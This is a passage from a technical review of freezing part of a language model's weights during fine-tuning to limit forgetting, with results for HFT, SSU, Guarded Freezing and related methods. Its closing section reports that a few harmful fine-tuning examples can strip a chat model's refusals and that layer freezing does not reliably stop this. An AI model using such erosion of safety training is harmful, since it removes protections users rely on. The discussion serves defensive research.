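3. In every layer, freeze two of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), chosen at random.
4. Freeze two of the three feed-forward matrices in each marked layer, and one of the three in each unmarked layer.
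5. Freeze one of the two normalisation blocks in every layer.
6. Leave the embeddings and the output head trainable.
7. Train with the ordinary loss and optimizer, then return to step 1 for the next dataset.

Marking the layers compensates for the odd number of feed-forward matrices. In Llama 2 7B, each layer has about 202 million weights. In an unmarked layer 61.1% of them are trained, and in a marked layer 38.9%, so exactly half of the layer weights across the model are trained. The frozen matrices are still used in every forward pass, and the trained ones adjust to them. Freezing also cuts training time by about 30%, because the software can skip some gradient computation.

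The new draw in step 7 matters only when there is more than one round of fine-tuning. Each matrix has an even chance of being trained in each round, so after eight rounds only about one matrix in 256 would never have been updated. HFT freezes a new random half of the latest model each round and doesn't reserve any weights for the original abilities.

The method needs some adjustment for other architectures, such as Llama 3. In that model, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the key and value matrices are smaller than the query matrix. Hui and colleagues therefore group the key and value matrices separately from the query matrix when choosing what to freeze.

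### The regularisation argument

Hui and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why HFT should work, which they adapt from Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Write $L_{new}$ for the loss on the new data, $\theta_0$ for the base weights and $M$ for the mask. Training with frozen weights means solving

$$\min_\theta L_{new}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|(I-M)(\theta-\theta_0)\|^2=0$$

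A standard device, the Lagrangian, turns this constraint into the penalty on frozen weights given earlier, with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\max_\lambda\;L_{new}(\theta)+\lambda\,\|(I-M)(\theta-\theta_0)\|^2$$

The problem is unchanged, because an unlimited $\lambda$ holds the frozen weights in place. The next step is the minimax inequality: taking the minimum first and the maximum second can't give a larger value than the other order. Fixing $\lambda=1$ can only lower the value further, which gives

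$$\min_\theta\max_\lambda\,[\,\cdot\,]\;\ge\;\max_\lambda\min_\theta\,[\,\cdot\,]\;\ge\;\min_\theta\;L_{new}(\theta)+\|(I-M)(\theta-\theta_0)\|^2$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]$ stands for the Lagrangian. Hui and colleagues conclude that HFT optimises an upper bound on a regularised version of the full fine-tuning loss. They add that this kind of regularisation makes the fine-tuned model more stable, so HFT can match or beat full fine-tuning.

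The algebra is right, but it proves very little. Any weights that satisfy the constraint have zero penalty, so they are also candidates in the softened problem on the right, with the same value. That problem has more candidates, so its minimum is no higher. The inequality shows only that a less restricted model can fit the new data at least as well as a restricted one, even with the penalty included.

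The old-task loss also appears nowhere in the argument. Take the earlier example of two weights, with old-loss curvature 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$. Start both at 0 and let the new loss be $\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(b-1)^2$. Freezing either weight lets training move the other to 1, so the new loss ends at 0.5 in both cases. The old loss rises by 50 if $b$ is frozen, but by only 0.5 if $a$ is frozen. The softened problem has a minimum of one third in both cases. Both masks therefore satisfy the same inequality, 0.5 ≥ 0.33, although freezing $b$ causes a hundred times as much forgetting. So the argument doesn't show why freezing one half of the weights is better than freezing another, or why freezing half is better than freezing a tenth.

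The stability claim rests on a separate theorem from Fu and colleagues, and it concerns a different kind of stability. It measures how much the model's loss on a training example changes when that example is removed from the new dataset. Under several assumptions, the average change is at most

$$\frac{2\rho^2}{\big(\Lambda_{min}+2(1-p)\big)\,n}$$

Here $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change, $\Lambda_{min}$ is the smallest curvature of the new loss at the solution, $p$ is the share of weights that train, and $n$ is the number of examples. Freezing half the weights adds 1 to $\Lambda_{min}$ in the denominator. If $\Lambda_{min}$ were 0.1, the bound would shrink by a factor of 11.

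The bound is a reason to expect less overfitting to a small new dataset, but not less forgetting. It accounts for how many weights train, regardless of which ones. It averages over random masks and applies to the softened problem with $\lambda=1$, where "frozen" weights can still move a little.

Choosing at random which weights to train did little for accuracy in Fu and colleagues' experiments. They trained 0.5% of the weights of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, on seven language tasks with ten random seeds each. The average score was 74.78 with full fine-tuning and 74.55 with randomly chosen weights, although they describe random selection as the better of the two. Choosing the weights with the largest gradients on the new task raised the average to 77.12.

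### Results after one round

Hui and colleagues tested HFT on the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. For supervised fine-tuning they used TÜLU V2, a mixture of open instruction datasets with human-written answers, model-written answers, shared chatbot conversations, worked reasoning and code. They trained each model for two passes over the data, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00002.

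They then ran direct preference optimization (DPO) on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers with preference judgements. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. The DPO runs in this comparison all start from the fully fine-tuned model, so HFT here means freezing half the weights only during DPO. They also tried the pilot's method at both stages, training every weight and then resetting half.

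| Model | General, 7B | Knowledge, 7B | General, 13B | Knowledge, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 34.4 | 22.9 | 45.0 | 15.7 |
| Supervised, full | 41.0 | 14.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 |
| Supervised, full then reset | 40.4 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 6.9 |
| Supervised, HFT | 42.9 | 18.1 | 50.1 | 7.8 |
| DPO, full | 41.9 | 10.7 | 47.4 | 2.3 |
| DPO, full then reset | 41.5 | 12.6 | 47.7 | 3.5 |
| DPO, HFT | 41.7 | 12.5 | 48.2 | 2.9 |

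After supervised fine-tuning, HFT did better than full fine-tuning on both measures at both model sizes. With HFT, the 7B model lost 4.8 points of factual knowledge instead of 8.2 and gained 8.5 points of general ability instead of 6.6. HFT also beat training all the weights and then resetting half of them. This makes sense, since matrices trained alongside frozen ones can adapt to them, while resetting half afterwards leaves a combination of matrices that never trained together.

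The gain in general ability is less certain than the gain in knowledge. At 7B, the largest part of it came from school maths, where the score rose from 25.0 to 30.5. All the maths scores for these models are whole or half points, which is consistent with a sample of 200 questions. If so, the gain is 11 more correct answers. The coding score fell from 36.9 to 34.6. AlpacaEval uses another model to compare chat answers with those of GPT-4. The 7B model won 5.59% of these comparisons with HFT and 6.96% with full fine-tuning, while the 13B model won 10.43% with HFT and 8.32% with full fine-tuning.

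Which half of the weights was frozen made little difference. Across five random seeds at 7B, general ability scores ranged from 42.6 to 42.9 and knowledge scores from 17.8 to 18.3. Hui and colleagues report no repeated runs of full fine-tuning, but its single scores of 41.0 and 14.7 are well below both ranges.

Preference training erased most of HFT's advantage. The 7B model scored 41.7 on general ability with HFT and 41.9 without it. HFT still kept more factual knowledge than full DPO, but no more than the cruder reset did. By then, the 13B model's knowledge scores were too low for the differences to mean much.

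A developer who adopted HFT would probably use it at both stages, and Hui and colleagues tested this. The 7B model scored 42.1 on general ability, and its knowledge average was 9.1, below the 10.7 it reached with full training at both stages. HFT had saved 3.4 points of knowledge in this model's supervised stage, but that advantage was gone after a second stage with half of the weights frozen. The 13B model scored 49.6 on general ability and 3.3 on knowledge, both slightly better than with full training.

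### Comparisons with other methods

Hui and colleagues ran a range of rival methods on the 7B model and the TÜLU V2 data, and HFT had the highest average over all nine tests:

| Method | General ability | Factual knowledge | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFT | 42.9 | 18.1 | 34.6 |
| DARE | 41.8 | 17.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 38.7 | 22.2 | 33.2 |
| LISA | 41.2 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| LoRA | 38.0 | 22.2 | 32.8 |
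| Mixout | 39.9 | 16.1 | 32.0 |

DARE drops part of the change after full fine-tuning, LISA trains a changing selection of layers, and AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that distributes its rank unevenly among the matrices. The two LoRA methods kept nearly all of the pretrained model's 22.9 points on the knowledge tests but gained much less general ability. Six of the nine tests measure general ability, so the average gives it twice the weight of knowledge. If the two groups had equal weight, HFT and AdaLoRA would tie at 30.5. HFT's lead over adapters here therefore depends partly on how much a developer values each group.

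Against full fine-tuning the pattern held on newer models. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the same data, averaged 60.3 on general ability and 29.3 on knowledge with HFT, compared with 59.1 and 24.8 without. Hui and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four other datasets:

| Training data | Test | Llama 3.1, full | Llama 3.1, HFT | Qwen 2.5, full | Qwen 2.5, HFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
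| Instruction following | IFEval | 61.0 | 67.1 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| Code | HumanEval | 43.9 | 51.8 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| Maths | GSM8K | 72.6 | 74.4 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| General instructions | Average of seven tests | 52.4 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 64.0 |

The top three rows measure skills the training data was meant to teach, and HFT scored higher on all of them. This is surprising if freezing simply gives up some learning for better retention, because the extra freedom that let full fine-tuning match or beat LoRA's validation loss should also help it against HFT. But test scores can diverge from validation loss, and a full update at a poorly chosen learning rate can do worse than a restricted one.

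### The learning-rate control

Freezing half of the matrices makes the total update smaller, so HFT might simply act like a lower learning rate. Hui and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by halving the learning rate for full fine-tuning. General ability fell from 41.0 to 40.4 and knowledge from 14.7 to 13.7, so the lower rate did not reproduce HFT's benefit. With a cosine learning-rate schedule, HFT scored 43.2 on general ability and 18.2 on knowledge, against 40.6 and 14.7 for full fine-tuning.

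This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that HFT beats a well-tuned full update, because it covers only two learning rates, one half the other. When Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of rates, the ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning reversed. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can learn a sequence of tasks without catastrophic forgetting when the developer also tunes the settings for retention. It recommends paying more attention to hyperparameters and evaluation than to the choice of algorithm. The published work on HFT doesn't yet include a comparison of that kind, so it shows an advantage only over full fine-tuning at roughly default settings.

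Checkpoints from the general-instruction runs suggest that HFT's advantage arises early in training. One fifth of the way through, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.7 on TriviaQA with HFT and 50.7 without it. At the end, the scores were 59.4 and 52.7, so the gap was about 7 points both times. A gentler start, like the one in Prashant and colleagues' adaptive schedule, might therefore close some of the gap without freezing any weights, though no experiment has tested this on these models.

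### Changing the share of trained weights

Hui and colleagues varied the share of layer weights that train from 8.3% to 91.7%. The steps are uneven because each matrix is either trained or frozen as a whole, and one attention matrix per layer is 8.3% of the weights while one feed-forward matrix is 22.3%. Hui and colleagues report that most of these settings beat full fine-tuning, and that as the share rises, knowledge clearly falls and general ability slowly rises. These results suggest that training half the weights is a reasonable compromise between knowledge and general ability.

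The exact scores they give for three of these shares don't follow that description. The table also includes their test of the embeddings and output head, which HFT normally trains:

| Share of layer weights trained | Embeddings and head | General ability | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.9% | Trained | 41.8 | 14.8 |
| 50.0% | Trained | 42.9 | 18.1 |
| 61.1% | Trained | 42.8 | 18.0 |
| 50.0% | Frozen | 42.7 | 13.7 |
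| 100% (full fine-tuning) | Trained | 41.0 | 14.7 |

Training less than half of the weights lowered knowledge scores by about as much as training all of them did. Nearly all of the drop was in TriviaQA, where the score was 24.0 with 38.9% of the weights trained, 32.8 with 50% and 31.3 with 61.1%. An unlucky random choice of weights is unlikely to be the cause, because the spread in TriviaQA scores over five seeds at 50% was only 1.5 points.

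Freezing the embeddings and head had a similar effect. Knowledge fell to 13.7, slightly below full fine-tuning, and TriviaQA fell to 24.1. The first version of Hui and colleagues' paper contradicted its own text by labeling the row with these bad scores as trained embeddings and the row with the good scores as frozen embeddings. Half of the layer weights of Llama 2 7B make up about 48% of the model, and adding the embeddings and head brings the total to about 52%, so the row with the bad scores, marked 48.0%, must be the one with frozen embeddings. The 2025 version corrects the labels.

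Hui and colleagues conjecture that the embeddings and output head store information closely tied to world knowledge, so fine-tuning has to update them. But if these parts store old knowledge, freezing them should preserve it. The pretrained model, which has the same embeddings and head, scored 22.9. The drop must come from how the fine-tuned layers work with an unchanged head, or else the score depends partly on a skill that fine-tuning teaches, such as giving the short answers that score well on exact match. The second possibility would also explain why training too few weights hurt. On a sequence of tasks, freezing the two parts reduced forgetting, but the loss in learning outweighed the benefit.

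These scores rise and then level off as the trained share of the weights increases, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of HFT. If frozen weights held the old knowledge and more freezing meant more retention, the scores should fall steadily.

### Whether any half will do

Hui and colleagues describe HFT as insensitive to the choice of weights. Their results across random seeds support this for draws that follow the procedure, which always spreads the frozen matrices over every layer and over both attention and feed-forward blocks. Other choices did worse: Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0 over seven tests with ordinary HFT and 52.4 with full fine-tuning, but 51.0 when they always froze the query and key matrices and 50.1 when they always froze the output and value matrices. Exam scores fell furthest, from 58.2 with ordinary HFT to 40.1 and 45.2 with these two fixed choices.

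One schedule began with every weight trainable and froze another 10% at each tenth of the run. It scored 54.1, between full fine-tuning and HFT. Hui and colleagues suggest that changing the mask during training disrupts the model's structure. A simpler interpretation is that every weight trained at the start of the run, when the TriviaQA gap appeared in their other runs.

An independent test supports the claim that freezing a random half of the weights causes less forgetting than a full update. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 on text in five languages that are rare in its pretraining data. Its chat and instruction-following scores fell by an average of 18.0% with HFT and 34.1% with full fine-tuning. Using a sample of the old data to choose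 which weights to freeze did much better than either.

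## Choosing which weights to freeze

A sample of old data shows which weights the model's existing abilities rely on. A developer without one can still choose by position and freeze, say, the lowest layers. They can also use the new data and update only the weights with the largest gradients, a rule that raised new-task scores for Fu and colleagues. But the old abilities may still need a weight that has a large gradient on the new task.

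### Scoring each weight

A simple importance score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking models by deleting weights, and multiplies the size of a weight by the activity of its input:

$$s_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the $j$-th number of the incoming vector and adds the result to the $i$-th number of the outgoing one. $\|X_j\|$ is the square root of the summed squares of that input over every token in the sample. As an invented example, take a matrix with four inputs and two outputs, and a sample of only two tokens:

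| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on the two tokens | 3, 4 | 0.3, 0.4 | 6, 8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Activity | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Weights to output 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weights to output 2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Scores for output 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Scores for output 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Column total of scores | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
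| Column total of weight sizes | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Freezing half of this matrix by column means freezing the two columns with the highest totals, which belong to inputs 3 and 1. Weight size alone would select inputs 2 and 4, because the largest weights here are attached to the inputs with the smallest values.

Diagonal Fisher information is closer to the curvature formula. It is the squared gradient of the old loss, averaged over old examples:

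$$F_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L_{old}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2\right]$$

At a minimum of the loss, the gradients from different examples average to zero, but each one can still be large, and they tend to be largest along weights where the loss curves most sharply. Under standard assumptions, $F$ therefore estimates the diagonal of the curvature matrix $H$. It leaves out the off-diagonal entries, which describe how changes to two weights interact. Computing $F$ also takes a backward pass, while Wanda needs only a forward pass.

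### Source-shielded updates

Yamaguchi and colleagues built their method, source-shielded updates (SSU), on the Wanda score. They ran 500 samples of OLMo 2's own instruction-tuning data through the model, scored every weight in the layers, added up the scores in each column and froze the half of each matrix's columns with the highest totals. The embeddings and output head stayed trainable, as in HFT. They then trained a separate copy of the model on 200 million tokens of raw text in each of five new languages (Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo).

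These are the averages for the 7B model. Chat ability covers four English tests of instruction following, chat quality and school maths, and the drop is relative to the original model. Higher is better in the other columns.

| Method | Drop in chat ability | Safety score | Translation into the new language | Reading comprehension in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.851 | 20.1 | 0.334 |
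| SSU | 5.9% | 0.850 | 31.0 | 0.403 |
| AdaLoRA | 9.0% | 0.824 | 19.9 | 0.318 |
| HFT | 18.0% | 0.826 | 29.8 | 0.377 |
| Random columns | 18.2% | 0.835 | 30.2 | 0.394 |
| Full fine-tuning | 34.1% | 0.797 | 30.7 | 0.393 |

SSU learned the new languages about as well as full fine-tuning did, with about a sixth of the damage. Randomly chosen columns did no better than HFT, so the benefit comes from the score. The pattern was the same at 13B, with a drop of 4.7% for SSU and 32.3% for full fine-tuning. Coding ability, which no step of the method targets, fell by 10.4% at 7B with SSU and 49.7% with full fine-tuning. After HFT, the model also slipped into the new language in 6.4% of its replies to English questions, compared with 1.0% after SSU.

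Choosing weights based on signals from the new data worked worse than choosing them at random. GMT, which discards the half of the gradients with the smallest absolute values at each step, lost 27.7% of chat ability. LoTA, which picks the weights to train through a short trial run on the new data, could match SSU's gains in Igbo only by training half of the weights, and English performance then fell by 19.9%, compared with 4.0% for SSU.

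The AdaLoRA row is less informative than it looks. The adapter hardly learned the languages, and it ran at rank 8 with the same learning rate as every other method, 0.00005, far below the roughly 0.001 that O'Neill and colleagues found best for LoRA. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search settings exhaustively. Full fine-tuning might also have forgotten less at a lower rate. The comparisons among SSU, HFT and random columns are more reliable because all three train half of the layer weights in the same way.

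SSU doesn't need the model's original training data. Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, worked as well for scoring as OLMo 2's own data, and 128 samples worked about as well as 500. English abilities generally improved as the share of frozen columns rose and levelled off at about 60%, but some of the Igbo scores fell sharply once the share passed 37.5%. On the newer OLMo 3 7B, the methods ranked in the same order, but the losses were smaller. English performance fell by 1.1% with SSU, 3.7% with HFT and 5.9% with full fine-tuning.

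### What a frozen column protects

The stated reason for freezing whole columns is wrong as algebra. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that in $Y=WX$ a frozen column of $W$ leaves the corresponding output unchanged. But each output is

$$y_i=W_{i1}x_1+W_{i2}x_2+W_{i3}x_3+\dots$$

so output $i$ depends on row $i$. Column $j$ holds the weights that carry input $j$ to all the outputs, which is also how they define a column elsewhere in the paper. Freezing it fixes what input $j$ contributes, and every output can still change through the other columns. Only a frozen row would fix an output, and only while its inputs stay the same.

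Freezing columns did work better in practice. After training on Igbo, the 7B model scored 67.0% on IFEval with frozen columns, almost the same as its original 67.5%. It scored 54.8% with frozen rows. Freezing the individual weights with the highest scores gave 45.7%, worse than the 56.4% from freezing random columns. The Igbo scores hardly differed among these versions, so the versions with low IFEval scores had learned Igbo about as well but retained less of their earlier ability.

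They attribute the element-wise result to disrupted feature transformations, but the invented matrix suggests a simpler cause. If training moves every trainable weight by 0.1 (Adam-type optimizers move weights by roughly equal amounts), freezing columns 1 and 3 limits the shift in output 1 on the second token to 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.12. Freezing the four highest-scoring individual weights instead leaves the small weight on input 3 trainable, so the output can shift by up to 0.1 × (8 + 0.8) = 0.88. That weight scores low even though its input is the most active, which makes changing it the most harmful.

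On this reading, the activity of the input matters much more than the current size of the weight. Liu and colleagues' formula is consistent with this, since forgetting grows with $\|\Delta W\,x\|^2$, which contains the change in the weights but not the weights themselves. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results on Igbo are also consistent with it. English performance fell by 4.3% with a score that uses only the average squared input, borrowed from the pruning method SparseGPT, compared with 4.0% with Wanda and 3.5% with Fisher. Choosing by weight size alone gave a drop of 17.9%, worse than the 13.5% from choosing columns at random. Summing Wanda's score over a column evens out the differences in weight size, which would explain why the score works by column but fails weight by weight.

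### Frozen neurons still drift

Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream, a running vector at each position, and adds its result to that vector. Updating a lower layer therefore changes the inputs to frozen neurons in higher layers.

Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, measured the effect of this input drift in a small image network, where the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones can be cut. The network learned to recognise everyday objects and then house-number digits. With 70% of its neurons frozen, it kept 57.3% accuracy on the objects when those connections were cut and 5.6% when they were left in place. Both versions reached about 81% on the digits. Full fine-tuning at a twentieth of the ordinary learning rate kept 32.6% on the objects, so freezing most of the network and training the rest at the ordinary rate preserved more accuracy only when the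 connections were also cut.

The residual stream makes that kind of sealing impractical in a transformer. Guarded Freezing, Aguilar's method, accepts the drift and tries to keep it small. It first freezes all the attention matrices, because attention accounted for about half of the drift that reached frozen neurons in Qwen3-1.7B. Then it freezes the feed-forward weights with the highest drift score:

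$$\pi_{ij}=r_i^2\;\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

If training changes a single weight $W_{ij}$ by $\delta$, output $i$ changes by $\delta x_j$, regardless of the weight's original size. If all the changes have the same size and random signs, the cross terms cancel on average, and the expected squared disturbance is a sum with one term per weight. The factor $r_i^2$ measures how strongly a change in output $i$ carries through the rest of the feed-forward block. For the up matrix, it is the average squared gate multiplier times the squared length of the down-matrix column for that output. In the invented matrix, the weight from input 3 to output 1 has a drift score 400 times that of the weight from input 2, although the weight itself is 30 times smaller.

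Aguilar tested the method by teaching 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Retention is the model's lowest accuracy across three multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 0.25. The last five rows show results from freezing attention and about 35% of each feed-forward matrix, and each figure is an average over nine random seeds.

| What stays fixed | Retention | Recall of the new facts |
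|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.577 | |
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random mask | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and the top Wanda scores | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| Attention and the top SSU columns | 0.487 | 0.988 |
| Attention and the top drift scores | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and the top Fisher scores | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Recall of the new facts is almost the same in every row, so none of these policies kept old abilities by failing to learn. Full fine-tuning reduced the model to guessing on its weakest test. The random mask recovered some of the loss, and a good score recovered twice as much. The order of the top three rows means little because Fisher leads the drift score by 0.009 and the drift score leads SSU by 0.015, both below the 0.031 that Aguilar treats as the smallest meaningful difference. The drift score also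 rates individual weights, and it beats Wanda applied weight by weight, so freezing individual weights can work when the score leaves out weight size.

In a separate test that froze attention and half of the feed-forward weights, HFT's way of choosing matrices gave about the same retention as choosing individual weights at random (0.474 versus 0.471). Choosing by drift score gave 0.518.

The score also needs very little data. Aguilar calibrated it on 12 short English prompts, and replacing their words with random tokens made almost no difference to retention (0.503 against 0.500). This removes the main practical obstacle to choosing weights, which is the lack of old data. *Model-Dowser* (2026) describes a similar data-free score for models that process images and text. That score also combines input activity with output sensitivity.

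The experiment used a learning rate of 0.0001 as a deliberate stress test. At half that rate, full fine-tuning kept 0.405 with the same recall of the new facts, more than attention freezing kept at the higher rate. Guarded Freezing at the lower rate kept about 0.55, so the benefits of freezing and a lower rate add up. But the drift score then beat a random mask by only 0.028. Across fifteen combinations of model, rate and number format, choosing by drift score instead of at random recovered between 20% and 46% of the loss that remained after attention freezing, so the gain is small when little loss remains.

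### The comparison with LoRA

Aguilar's comparisons with LoRA are mixed, partly because of the number format. Many models train in bf16, a 16-bit format too coarse to register a small change to a large weight, so ordinary bf16 freezes large weights by accident. At a learning rate of 0.0001, rounding discards the typical update to about 35% of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-1.7B, and Aguilar bases the masks' budget on that share. The main freezing runs avoided this accidental freezing by rounding up or down at random, so that small updates count on average. The LoRA runs kept the fixed model in ordinary bf16 and the adapters in 32-bit numbers.

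On Qwen2.5-1.5B, whether Guarded Freezing beat LoRA depended on the rounding. With random rounding, Guarded Freezing kept 0.524, compared with 0.572 for LoRA. When both used ordinary bf16, Guarded Freezing kept 0.625 and LoRA still kept 0.572, with nearly equal recall. The accidental freezing caused by ordinary bf16 rounding probably helped, since it froze even more of the model than the mask did.

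On Qwen3-0.6B, with 32-bit numbers throughout, freezing led LoRA by 0.064 at similar recall. On Qwen3-1.7B the two were about equal, with LoRA keeping 0.513 and freezing 0.502, but the number formats again didn't match, and LoRA learned only 16% of the facts at another learning rate. On SmolLM2-1.7B, freezing kept more than LoRA but learned less. These results suggest that a well-chosen mask can compete with LoRA on small models, but they don't show that either method is better in general.

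### Attention, feed-forward layers and the output head

Freezing attention suited Aguilar's task because the model had to learn new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 16,000 short questions, half of which it could already answer. They then tested it on other facts it had known before this training.

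| Part that trained | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Attention-only training kept the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. Full fine-tuning on data without the unknown questions kept 95.8% of the old facts, so the new facts caused the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers makes sense when a round teaches a format or style, but not when it has to add knowledge. On Alpaca, attention-only training ended with 86.0% of a set of old facts correct, against 79.5% for full fine-tuning. Its answer quality on AlpacaEval rose from 38.8% to 47.2%, slightly below the 50.5% from full fine-tuning. *AWARe* (2026), which freezes the 30% of neurons with the highest activity, also trains attention and freezes the feed-forward blocks, the opposite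 of Aguilar's choice.

HFT and SSU both leave the output head unfrozen, and some of the forgetting may happen there. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze one group of weights at a time, measured how much forgetting each freeze removed, and traced the forgetting to the output-head rows for tokens absent from the new data. At each position, the loss pushes down the scores of all tokens except the correct one, so the score of a token that is never correct is only ever pushed down. Freezing the input embeddings of the same tokens changed forgetting by less than 2% either way. Freezing the output-head rows failed to help in a 160-million-weight model at a very high learning rate. The approach also seems to conflict with Hui and colleagues' result that freezing the embeddings and the head together lowered factual scores, though they froze every row, including the ones the new task uses.

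### Freezing from the bottom up

The embeddings and lowest layers are the only part of a transformer that a developer can freeze together without any input drift. No trainable weights come before them, so they compute exactly what they did before fine-tuning.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, give a different reason for freezing these layers. They argue that much apparent forgetting leaves a model's knowledge in place but damages its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge in the form a task requires. To test this, they pretrained a small model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them (Task 0), and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

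Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. That seems too fast for the model to have lost the facts about 100,000 people. To check, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout the run, fine-tuned each for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves share no answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have failed. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one.

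The early steps do the harm because of where they point. At the start of Task 1, the direction that lowers the new loss is the one that raises the loss on Task 0. The first 150 updates also lie in nearly the same space as the updates that had taught Task 0, so they mostly undo them. Later updates lie in a very different space, most clearly in the bottom layers and the input embeddings, and shifts that begin there build up on the way to the output. For a simplified network with $L$ linear layers, the researchers bound the total shift by

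$$L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X^0\|$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of each layer's update, $\delta$ limits the size of its weights and $X^0$ is the input. Freezing layers reduces the number of terms that add up to the shift. But the bound would shrink equally for any layers, so the case for choosing the bottom ones rests on the measurements.

Plain fine-tuning left Task 0 accuracy at 11%. Penalizing changes to weights with high Fisher scores raised it to 13%. Freezing the input embeddings and the bottom seven layers, and stopping as soon as the model had learned Task 1, raised it to 44%. Replaying a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%. All of these models scored over 99% on Task 1. Freezing prevented only part of the accuracy loss, even though the recovery test implies that nearly all the knowledge was still there.

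The right number of frozen layers depends on the new data. When Llama 3 8B Instruct learned the eight TRACE tasks in sequence, freezing the bottom three layers raised its final average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When the same model learned ten rounds of new facts, freezing three layers from the start lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 53.8%, while freezing one layer only after the first round raised it to 70.9%. Zheng and colleagues recommend freezing more layers when the model already knows the kind of task. When the format and the facts are new, they recommend freezing fewer layers, and only after the first round.

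*LoKI*, a 2026 method by Wang, Ping and colleagues, instead spreads the trainable weights evenly over the layers. It trains only part of each feed-forward down matrix and freezes the rest of the model. To choose that part, the researchers ran exam questions from 57 subjects through the model and estimated how much each row of the down matrix contributed to its answers. For each estimate, they scaled the row's contribution up from zero in seven steps and averaged the gradient of the answer's score over those steps. They then trained the rows that most often contributed least, choosing the same number in each layer.

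In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was fine-tuned to call software tools. With 30% of the rows trainable, it scored 58.9 on a public tool-calling leaderboard, level with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Its scores on six general tests fell by an average of 1.2%, compared with 4.9% for DoRA and 16.1% for an ordinary LoRA model released by the dataset's makers.

The equal quota seems to matter more than the score. On a model with half a billion weights and 10% of rows trainable, the average loss was 8.9% with LoKI, 30.5% when the lowest-scoring rows were trained without quotas, and 39.0% when the highest-scoring rows were trained. Neither variant used random rows with equal quotas, so the score's own contribution remains unclear. The same model forgot less with 30% of rows trainable, with an average loss of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which was 0.4 times that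 of the 10% run, so the result may not be evidence against freezing.

### Safety training

Fine-tuning can also erode a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the new data is harmless. Freezing some weights protects this behavior fairly well in that case. When the 7B model was fine-tuned on new-language text, its safety score fell from 0.851 to 0.797 with full updates but only to 0.850 with SSU. The 13B model's score still fell 2.0% with SSU.

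In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten harmful examples known to undermine its refusals. With no layers frozen, attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded 99.8% of the time. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced the rate to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.2%. They present this as evidence that the safety training was still present in the model, but warn that it doesn't make freezing a defence against attacks.

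Later work supports this warning. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that freezing chosen layers can help preserve refusals when a few harmful examples enter the data by accident, but fails when there are more of them or someone added them on purpose. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an analysis of smaller units, in which freezing the neurons most critical to safety also did not generally prevent later fine-tuning from removing it.

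*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which filters the training data instead, argues that freezing weights for safety preserves a model's baseline safety but limits how far it can adapt. SSU is a partial counterexample, because it kept the 7B model's safety score and still learned the new languages as well as full fine-tuning did. However, it chose which columns to freeze using a score for general ability, computed on ordinary instruction data, and the new text contained no deliberate attempt to undo the safety training.

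## Keeping pretrained weights fixed and training a low-rank addition

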